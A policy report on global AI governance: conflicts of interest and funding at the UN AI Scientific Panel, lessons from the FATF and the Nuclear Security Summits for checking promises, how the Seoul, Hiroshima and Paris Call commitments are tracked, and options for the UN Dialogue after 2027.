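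Supporters of admitting company employees can also argue that disclosure and recusal make conflicts of interest visible, whereas a ban on employees may only hide them, because an academic whose laboratory is funded by a company's grants would still qualify.

The EU bars people with conflicts of interest involving AI providers from the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act, and members must publish a declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission (2025) wrote in its rules that members should be "independent from any provider". Before the Commission settled those rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged it to avoid even the appearance of a conflict in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024).

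The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, 20 more than the UN Panel has. That weakens the claim that excluding company employees would leave nobody qualified.

But the EU panel can vote by simple majority to send the EU's AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand documents from the company and test the model. An employee of an AI company who sat on the panel would help decide whether to start an investigation of that company or a competitor. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, so the panel needs insiders less. The UN Panel has neither power, so a mistaken vote would do less harm and inside knowledge is more useful.

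The inside knowledge of AI company employees may still be worth less to a panel than it seems, because they usually have to keep their employer's secrets. They can judge whether a published claim is plausible, but they could do that as advisers rather than members. The ozone panels are only a partial precedent for making them members, because the engineers on those panels came mostly from companies that bought ozone-depleting chemicals, while Microsoft, Google and Meta sell AI.

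*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would exclude people with direct ties to industry or government from the central expert committee that writes the annual report. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, and companies would also have an advisory council. The Panel now has seven working groups, so up to 21 people with industry ties could take part, many more than at present.

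Companies also have other routes into the UN. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported in July that the ITU was setting up a commission on AI, with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as co-chair and Amazon's chief executive as a member. Salesforce's chief scientist is on the Panel.

The Oxford proposal seems the best model for the members who take over in 2029. People who work for AI developers or own large stakes in them would publicly declare those interests and advise the working groups, but they would not approve the findings. The current members accepted their seats under different rules, so it would be fairer to let them finish their terms with published recusals. If the Panel badly needed a company researcher, that person could take leave and join as a full member, but someone would have to replace the lost salary.

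### What the budgets pay for

The Panel's members are unpaid. Bengio said most of them had two or three meetings a week. If meetings and drafting took one day a week between the first meeting in March and publication on 1 July, the 40 members together gave about 680 working days, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Either their employers paid for that time or the members gave up evenings and weekends. A technology company can spare a researcher more easily than an underfunded university can, so unpaid seats give companies an advantage even when the selection is fair.

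The UN must support the Panel and the Dialogue from "existing resources", so staff with other duties do the work. Governments like this formula because it makes a new body easier to approve. The United States joined the consensus on the cyber Mechanism but insisted in its *Explanation of vote* that the Mechanism must not add "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget.

The formula also leaves unclear who is in charge of the staff. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to be the secretariat and preferred a wider group of agencies. But the UN says that office now coordinates the secretariat. Oweke adds that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations.

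Voluntary contributions pay for some of the rest. The Panel's preliminary report names four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from help in kind. The resolution requires contributions to be "made public". Naming the donors arguably meets that requirement, but it leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, has also received money from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this under the article.

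The climate and biodiversity panels have more secure funding. Each has a central budget of about $10 million a year, mostly from governments' voluntary contributions, and a permanent secretariat of a few dozen people at most. Their authors, like the UN Panel's members, are unpaid.

The IPCC's central budget pays for the secretariat, large meetings, translation, and travel for authors and delegates from poorer countries. Host governments separately pay for most of the technical staff who support its three working groups. IPBES spends its budget on much the same things, but also on technical staff, training and work with holders of Indigenous knowledge.

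The UN Panel could operate on less money because governments don't meet to approve its reports. If ten full-time staff cost $200,000 each, travel and accommodation cost $5,000 per member for each of two meetings a year, and translation, editing and outside reviews cost $600,000, the total would be $3 million a year. The two meetings would account for only $400,000 of that.

The Panel, however, has asked for meetings. Bengio credited an April retreat in Madrid with settling the report's structure, and he appealed to governments to fund more of these gatherings. Spain had offered in February to host the first in-person meeting. A single government can pay for a retreat, but permanent staff need annual funding.

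### When a donor pulls out

A donor can influence a panel without asking for a particular conclusion. It can fund only a brief on a subject it favours, or pay so late that staff drop one it dislikes. Members may also avoid an awkward finding because they expect the donor to object. The climate panel's budget dispute in 2026 showed that governments can use money as leverage over a timetable even when most of them want the work to continue.

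The United States has historically been the IPCC's largest donor. In 2017 the first Trump administration moved to end its funding for the panel. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the gap, and the panel completed its assessment.

The second administration went further. In February 2025 it kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended a contract for technical staff who supported the working group on limiting climate change. The group, which had an American co-chair and relied on the United States for much of its support, lost experienced staff early in a new cycle. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES.

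When the US government put forward no candidates to be IPCC authors in 2025, an alliance of American universities did, so the panel kept some American authors. Having several routes to nomination therefore protects a panel against any one government leaving it or controlling it.

The UN Panel is also exposed to American funding decisions, although the United States is not among its four named funders. Its "existing resources" come partly from the UN's regular budget, and the American share of that budget is 22 per cent. Late payment leaves every UN office with less staff time to spare. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, which supplies some of the Panel's staff, at the end of December 2026.

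Replacing the lost money can make the Panel dependent on a new donor. If Germany, Japan or Spain covered most of its costs, a change of government there could leave the Panel short of money again. A reserve covering a year of basic costs would give the Panel time to find other donors without making concessions to any of them.

### Safeguards, and how a breach would show

International bodies differ widely in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open approach for the UN Panel, along with a standing conflict-of-interest committee and pooled funding.

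Full publication could put off good applicants or expose members who live under hostile governments. Publishing income and shareholdings in broad bands would reduce that problem, and the committee could withhold details that put someone in danger.

| Safeguard | Who can adopt it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Each member publishes jobs, grants, shareholdings and recent employers, and updates the list every year | The Panel | A company filing or news report reveals a tie that is missing from the list |
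| A committee with outside members decides on recusals and publishes them | The Panel | Meeting records or drafts show a member working on a subject after stepping aside from it |
| The Panel publishes drafts, review comments and its replies | The Panel | A finding becomes weaker between drafts, and no comment or new evidence explains the change |
| Donors pay into a common fund, and the UN publishes amounts and conditions | The Assembly and UN staff | A new brief matches the terms of a separate gift |
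| No donor provides more than a fifth of the fund | The Assembly | The yearly accounts show a larger share |
| UN staff may organise the work but not write or edit findings | The Assembly and UN staff | The editing history shows that UN staff changed a conclusion |
| Terms overlap, and only the Assembly can remove a member, for stated reasons | The Assembly | Several members leave soon after a disputed report, without a published explanation |

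Limiting each donor to a fifth of the funding would require at least five donors, and the Panel has named four. Applying the limit at once might force the Panel to turn money away, so the Assembly could phase it in over three years.

The Panel can adopt the first three safeguards before its next report, without waiting for the 2027 review. At the February vote, Britain urged members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. Public declarations should come first, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the recusals are adequate.

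Self-censorship would be the hardest breach to detect, because a finding that nobody proposes never appears in the drafts. Each year the Panel could ask a few scientists with no ties to AI developers or to the Panel's donors to separately assess the same evidence on one contested subject. If their conclusions were consistently harsher or milder than the Panel's, the conflict-of-interest committee would have a reason to investigate. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the Panel had not censored itself, because scientists in the same field tend to rely on the same published research, and companies produce much of it.

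## Checking whether governments and companies keep their promises

Somebody other than the Panel would have to check whether governments and companies have kept their promises about AI, and most of the promises made since 2023 are too vague to check.

Governments have more practice at checking promises in other fields. They have reviewed one another's controls on money laundering for decades. Between 2010 and 2016, their leaders met four times to make pledges about guarding nuclear material and report on them.

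### Five steps from a promise to a record

Suppose a government promises to "strengthen oversight of medical AI". A forum could track that promise only after five further steps:

1. **A measurable text.** The government promises that by the end of 2028 its health regulator will employ 20 people who can test medical AI systems.
2. **A baseline.** The regulator publishes how many such people it employs now. If the answer is 18, the promise is worth little.
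3. **A reporting form.** Every government answers the same questions on the same date, so readers can compare the answers and notice when one is missing.
4. **Someone who checks.** This person might ask for staff records, or visit the regulator and watch a test.
5. **A consequence.** A government that misses its target might lose money or a benefit, or might only have to explain itself in public.

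A forum needs some evidence of results as well as a count of laws and staff. The count could include 20 testers who sit idle because hospitals refuse to let them in. Governments also like to choose targets that they are about to reach anyway.

The fourth step is usually the most contested. The main methods differ in how hard they make it to hide a broken promise:

| Method, weakest first | Who judges | Main weakness |
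|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Whoever made the promise | Authors can leave out their failures |
| Published comparison | Outsiders who score public documents | Good work that nobody has published earns no credit |
| Peer review of states | Experts and officials who apply an agreed method to another country | Reviewers may go easy on allies, or on countries that will review them next |
| Outside inspection | Inspectors with a right of access | Few governments or companies agree to it |

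A weaker method that covers everyone can be more useful than inspections in two willing countries. The methods also work together, since reviewers and inspectors usually start from what a country has reported about itself.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. According to *Financial Action Task Force*, the body's thirtieth-anniversary history, the G7 wanted FATF to study how criminals launder money, review what governments had already done about it and set out what more they needed to do.

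Members kept the FATF going through a series of temporary mandates. BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reports that they renewed it in 2004 for eight years, its longest mandate at the time, partly because they had added terrorist financing to its work. The mandate became open-ended only in 2020. Ministers announced the change in FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), recognising that the FATF had "evolved from a temporary forum" into a lasting commitment.

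The FATF's standard consists of 40 Recommendations, on subjects from banks' checks on customers to police powers. Members promise to implement them and to undergo peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, which the FATF publishes.

The FATF's plenary decides by consensus, as the cyber talks do. The rule probably does less damage at the FATF because members agree to the method and to publishing the results before they know how their own country will score.

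#### South Africa's evaluation

In November 2019 a team led by staff of the International Monetary Fund visited South Africa, whose previous evaluation dated from 2009. The team rated the country's laws and powers separately from the results they achieved:

| | June 2021 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and powers (40 Recommendations) | 20 compliant or largely compliant | 37 compliant or largely compliant |
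| Results (11 outcomes) | None high or substantial, 8 moderate, 3 low | Not rated again |

The two lowest ratings for laws and the two lowest for results count as poor, according to a presentation to South Africa's parliament that the monitoring group PMG posted. South Africa therefore met half of the legal standard and did poorly on every measure of results.

FATF's *South Africa's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) reports that the country had a solid legal framework but failed to pursue serious cases, including "state capture", in which politicians and businesses conspired to influence government decisions for their own benefit. Investigators received useful financial intelligence but lacked the skills and resources to seek out money launderers. A single combined rating would have hidden much of this.

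The mutual evaluation report on South Africa was published in October 2021, almost two years after the visit. The country had 18 months to take remedial steps, according to the National Treasury's *Treasury on South Africa’s anti-money laundering mutual evaluation report*. Parliament's amendments to five laws took effect as a single act in December 2022, but in February 2023 the FATF still placed the country on its list of "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", usually called the grey list.

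South Africa and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) agreed on 22 action items. Reviewers tracked them for more than two years and visited again in July 2025 to see whether the reforms would last. South Africa's National Treasury reports in *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025) that the FATF removed the country from its greylist in October 2025, after 32 months.

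#### What the lists do

The FATF cannot fine anyone, so the consequences of a listing come mostly from banks and regulators elsewhere. After the latest update, on 30 October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their procedures. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list.

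The FATF also keeps a second, harsher list of three countries. It calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar. Countries on the grey list can see that they may face similar measures if they stall. In October the FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

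#### Laws, practice or paperwork

The evidence is strongest for changes in law. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022) reports that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier. FATF itself called this "huge progress".

Of the countries assessed, 52 per cent had laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent achieved the intended results, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. A commentary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, concludes that the 120 assessed countries had largely treated the reforms as a "check the box" exercise.

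That conclusion may be too harsh. The FATF began rating results separately in 2013, so most countries have only one set of these ratings. The ratings show that practice was weak, but there is no earlier baseline for judging whether it was improving.

In South Africa, 17 more Recommendations reached an acceptable rating in just over three years. FATF's *South Africa's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) covers only these legal and technical ratings. Leaving the grey list also required evidence that the reforms were working, so the change was not limited to laws and rules. But most public information about that evidence comes from the South African government, which wanted to leave the list. The next full evaluation, due to finish in October 2027, will be a better test.

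The effect of the listing is also hard to separate from that of the evaluation. *South Africa's Exit from the FATF Grey List* (Krafzik, 2026) traces the listing to weaknesses that the 2021 report identified. The new laws came before the listing, so the threat of it may have mattered as much as the listing itself. The government, already embarrassed by state capture, might have made some of these changes anyway.

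A forum on AI could easily copy the separate ratings for laws and results, but the grey list would be harder to copy. A list of countries with weak AI oversight would probably name many small states with few regulators, while the most advanced systems come mainly from the United States and China. Either country could block its own listing if the forum decided by consensus, and there would be no equivalent of the world's banks to act on the list.

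### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

Countries at the Nuclear Security Summits agreed on a communiqué each time, but much of the practical work came from pledges outside it. Individual governments brought their own pledges, called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of governments also brought joint pledges, called "gift baskets". These did not need everyone's consent, so one reluctant country could not stop the others from going further.

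Governments reported on their progress at the following summit. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, a few days before the Seoul summit. The promise specified a quantity and a deadline, and other governments could confirm the outcome because the material went to Russia with American help.

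By the White House's count in 2016, countries had made more than 260 national commitments at the first three nuclear security summits and had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. The figure relied heavily on governments' own reports. Outsiders could confirm that a country had shipped uranium or ratified a treaty, but it was much harder to confirm that it had improved the "security culture" at its power stations. Governments also chose their own pledges, so a cautious government could easily fulfill all of them.

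Russia stayed away from the last summit. The other leaders agreed on action plans for five organisations that would continue the work, among them the UN, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials, which meets each year alongside the IAEA's general conference.

Several results of the summits outlasted them. Thirty-five countries promised in 2014 to follow the IAEA's security guidelines and to invite peer reviews. The IAEA circulated their statement as an official document that any state could join, and China and India later did. The summits had also urged countries to ratify an amended treaty on protecting nuclear material, which entered into force in May 2016.

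But officials could not replace the pressure of a deadline for their president to announce something. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that ranks countries' protection of nuclear material, found in 2020 that improvement had slowed significantly since the summits ended. The easiest material to remove had already gone by then, which may explain part of the slowdown. The promises that lasted best were those written into a treaty or taken on by a permanent organisation.

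### The AI summits and the promises made in Seoul

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and moved to Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At Bletchley, governments issued a joint declaration on the safety of advanced AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the series with inspiring national AI safety institutes, and argues that holding summits regularly created some accountability even without a formal structure.

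The promises companies made in Seoul are a good test of that argument. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The signatories included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They promised to assess their models for severe risks, decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

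They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they would do this, before the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the easiest promise to check because it required a specific document by a set date.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung among eight companies that failed to keep the commitment, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

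The other Seoul promises are much harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

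These scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did, and a young industry was bound to score badly against aviation's standards. Vague wording is a more serious problem for anyone tracking the promises. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and her co-authors conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept such commitments. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without explaining why.

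Nobody at the summits was responsible for checking whether promises were kept. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each host government supplied the secretariat for its own summit. It recommends a permanent secretariat whose tasks would include asking companies whether they were keeping their promises. METR and other outside groups did the tracking instead. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" that civil society groups published after the deadline.

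Outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal, which was already a problem with the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that six of the seven original signatories answered when *MIT Technology Review* asked them a year later what they had done. The study itself scored companies on public information. With either method, a company that protects its models well but says little about it can look worse than one that publicizes its efforts well.

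Some places now have laws that penalize companies for breaking their promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Fines also give companies a reason to make vague promises, which regulators can counter only by specifying what a framework must contain.

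### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and by December had agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024 ministers committed to monitoring how companies applied it. The OECD then wrote a voluntary reporting form, which it launched at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The HAIP reporting form had 39 questions, on topics such as how a company tests for risks and labels AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on specific models, and ten mixed the two. Several answered "not applicable" to multiple questions. These differences made the reports hard to compare, even though the organisations had all used the same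 form.

Writing the reports did help some companies coordinate teams that had been managing risks separately, and the form may push less experienced firms to improve their procedures. But these benefits do not show that the reports are accurate, and the OECD publishes submissions without reviewing or verifying them.

Version 2.0 followed in May 2026. The OECD (2026) shortened the form, mainly to make it easier for small and medium-sized firms to complete. Participation has grown, with 35 reports dated 2026 by late November, compared with 25 for the whole of 2025. The participants include a preparatory school in South Korea, which has submitted two reports. But 9 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 have not done so again, among them Amazon and SoftBank, and Meta, xAI and Mistral have never submitted a report.

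The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the framework's success. Ten reports from the companies with the most advanced models would provide more information about severe risks than a hundred from firms that use other companies' models.

Even a complete report may omit the most important information. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that companies still do not have to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses each one. It recommends that companies report on a fixed set of controls, such as the 72 kinds of practice in the US government's voluntary AI risk framework. Readers could then see which controls a company lacks and whether it adds them the following year.

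Companies may resist this. Bogen et al. write that participants in a University of Tokyo study objected to ranking or scoring the reports. A company that volunteers information does not want to be penalised for it while competitors that disclose nothing go unpenalised. Publishing a list of large developers that have not reported would remove some of the advantage of staying silent, and would not require scoring.

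### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Treasury Secretary also took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Tracking the promises requires knowing who made them, and even the list of signatories is uncertain. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The additional governments may have joined later.

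In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, clearer responsibility for harm, and better sharing of warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

Some of what the signatories agreed to is more concrete than the Seoul commitments. They promised to put the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a public repository, and anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists. But checking the shutdown mechanisms would require an inspector who could watch a company use one.

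But the signatories set no deadlines, no shared limits on risk and no date for reporting back. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no force. That is a fair description of the text, but a declaration can still become the basis for a stricter one, as the early reports in the cyber talks did.

### Rewriting one promise

The Paris Call says developers will "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators, as appropriate", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". So a company could allow no outside tests for five years and say that none had been appropriate.

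*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* offers a way to repair such clauses. This 2025 paper describes how a company or its auditors can turn a broad commitment into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can confirm. Auditors already work this way in finance. Applied to the clause on outside testing, the five steps might look like this:

| Step | Paris Call | Checkable version |
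|---|---|---|
| Measurable text | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | From 1 July 2027, an independent evaluator will have at least ten working days to test each covered model before the company releases it |
| Baseline | None | By 1 April 2027, each company will list the covered models it released in 2026 and any outsiders who tested them before release |
| Reporting form | A standard format that signatories have yet to write | On the day of release, the company will publish one page giving the evaluator, dates, risks tested, access allowed, conclusions and anything it removed |
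| Checker | None | Government AI institutes from two countries other than the company's own will confirm the details with the evaluator |
| Consequence | None | Signatory governments will publish a yearly list of tests done and missed, and will consider it when they buy AI systems |

An evaluator could be defined as "independent" if it owned no part of the company it evaluates and earned less than a tenth of its income from that company. A "covered model" could be one whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold the EU's AI Act already uses.

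That threshold is convenient because companies can calculate it, but it is only a rough guide to danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. The signatories would therefore need to review the threshold at least once a year.

Ten working days matches the one- to two-week minimum for a METR evaluation. Companies will object that they sometimes have to release a model urgently, for example to fix a security flaw. The text could allow this if they published the reason the same day and completed the test within a month. They would keep the discretion that "as appropriate" gives them, but everyone could see how often they used it.

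The checkers would only have to establish whether and when the test took place, and what access the evaluator had. They would not certify the model as safe, which nobody can yet do reliably, because small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might cause harm. The rewritten promise also applies only from release, so it would not cover models that a company uses only internally. Covering those would require inspectors with access to the company's records, which few developers are likely to accept in a voluntary agreement.

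A stricter text might also attract fewer signatures. Google and Meta did not sign even the loose version, and some current signatories might leave if governments tightened it. To avoid this, willing companies and governments could adopt the rewritten promise as an addition to the Paris Call, as with the gift baskets. If even four or five companies took part, customers and regulators could compare their record with that of competitors that reported nothing. If the others still refused after two years, governments would have a tested form and some evidence of its cost, which they would need before making it compulsory.

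## Comparing the options for the AI Dialogue after 2027

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres asked governments for something more ambitious, an international framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. The Dialogue is an obvious place to discuss the framework, but it has no meeting planned after May 2027. The Assembly could let the Dialogue end, keep it as it is, give it more to do, or hand its work to another body.

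### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the summit. More than 250 people attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Guterres told them that no single way of managing AI risks suits every country. He seems to want shared terms and comparable tests rather than a single set of rules.

His framework would have six parts, which allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists:

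- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods for testing AI systems
- agreed standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- outside evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models
- help for every country in applying the other five.

News reports differ on how much Guterres wants within a year. In allAfrica's account, which comes from the UN's own news service, he asked governments to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within that time. Governments could easily start talks within a year but would have very little time to finish them. They needed most of a year to negotiate resolution 79/325, even though it gave no one any power over companies.

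Independent oversight would take longest. An overseer would need access to models before their release, and companies and their home governments control that access. Shared terms and basic transparency requirements could come much sooner.

Guterres's successor will decide how hard to press for the framework. Interest in AI is widespread. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's annual gathering in 2026, up from three in 2017.

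The summit also called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI systems run on, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund to build capacity.

Two leaders suggested using market power instead of waiting for a UN agreement. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a country that buys access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. A country with a large market could insist on either condition, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and would probably have to buy jointly with its neighbours.

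### Proposals for the Dialogue

The most detailed plan predates the Geneva meeting. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for the Center on International Cooperation, proposed a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes:

1. A framework for evaluating the most advanced models.
2. A declaration on AI and the integrity of information, including during elections.
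3. A framework for access to computing power, data and skills.
4. Guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
5. A mechanism for making national rules compatible.
6. A paper on options for long-term institutions, such as a council or an observatory.

The proposed schedule allowed 24 months: six to settle the scope, twelve to explore the subjects, and six to negotiate a text for the Assembly. A small secretariat would support the work, and a "light successor mechanism" would continue it afterwards. If the schedule started at publication in January 2026, it would end around January 2028, four months after the review of the Compact.

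The plan is already behind schedule. Camelli and de Mooij wanted the first Dialogue to confirm the six annexes, but the Geneva co-chairs reported four very general points of agreement. Governments had also rejected stronger outputs before the Dialogue existed. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the fourth revision still provided for a "declaration" after negotiators dropped the planned resolution on AI governance. The final text dropped the declaration as well.

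Any one of the annexes could occupy diplomats for years. The second is especially ambitious because it would set "enforceable expectations" for online platforms, although the minimum version of the Roadmap has no binding obligations. The proposed small secretariat is easier to adopt. The sixth annex would also be useful on its own, if UN staff wrote it before September 2027 instead of leaving it until the end.

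Some civil society groups want a narrower product sooner. After Geneva, five coalitions asked for a working group on content authenticity, meaning ways to tell where an image, recording or text came from. They wanted the group to have specific deliverables before the New York meeting and to put civil society "at its centre", according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The second pair of co-chairs took office less than seven months before that meeting, which leaves hardly enough time to set up the group, let alone finish any of its work.

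The coalitions also want binding accountability standards, bans on some uses of AI, and more speaking time for women and Indigenous peoples. The co-chairs could grant the speaking time themselves, but the other two requests would need agreement among governments that have not yet negotiated even a summary.

The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, considers AI "first and foremost a development issue". In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their own data. It wants governments to carry out their existing promises, with financing and measurable progress. A renewed Dialogue that produced another set of principles would do little to meet that demand.

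### Where the major powers stand

The United States is the clearest opponent of a stronger UN role. It alone pushed back when governments launched the Dialogue in September 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

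The United States has been less absolute in practice. It let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote and sent Strickland to Geneva, where she asked governments to treat industry as a full partner and argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do (G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). In September 2026 President Trump gathered leading executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

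The US government wants to see advanced models early. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. It may therefore object less to testing than to UN involvement in it. A voluntary technical group that companies could join would be easier for the government to tolerate than an international overseer.

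China supports the UN process while building its own institution. It joins developing countries in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, and its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke at the Dialogue about closing the gaps between countries. Chinese officials present China as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI.

At the ITU's summit that week, a Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. That suggests some interest in common tests, though pooling methods is very different from letting foreigners test an unreleased Chinese model.

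The European Union has the least reason to choose a single venue. Its representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has its own binding rules but has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In June 2026 it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and mineral supplies.

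Most members of the Group of 77, the developing-country bloc, have the most to lose if the Dialogue ends. In January 2026 the group welcomed the Dialogue's creation "within the United Nations". Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He probably meant discussions in smaller groupings outside the UN, because every UN member could join the talks that created the Dialogue. If so, about two-thirds of the delegations in Geneva came from countries that had no part in AI discussions outside the UN.

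No major power can block renewal alone. The Assembly appointed the Panel by a vote over American objections, and it could renew the Dialogue the same way. But a majority cannot make an American or Chinese company share its test results, so opposition from either country would limit what a renewed Dialogue could do.

### Rival venues

The OECD is the strongest candidate for technical work on reporting. It runs the Hiroshima reporting framework and already has a system for classifying AI incidents, which it wants more governments to adopt. However, Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they issued in June 2026, a month after the OECD updated the reporting form. One omission proves little, but the framework is voluntary and so depends on political encouragement. The OECD also does not include China.

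China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They saw the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models. The organisation barely existed at the time, and their view could change if China provides money or computing power.

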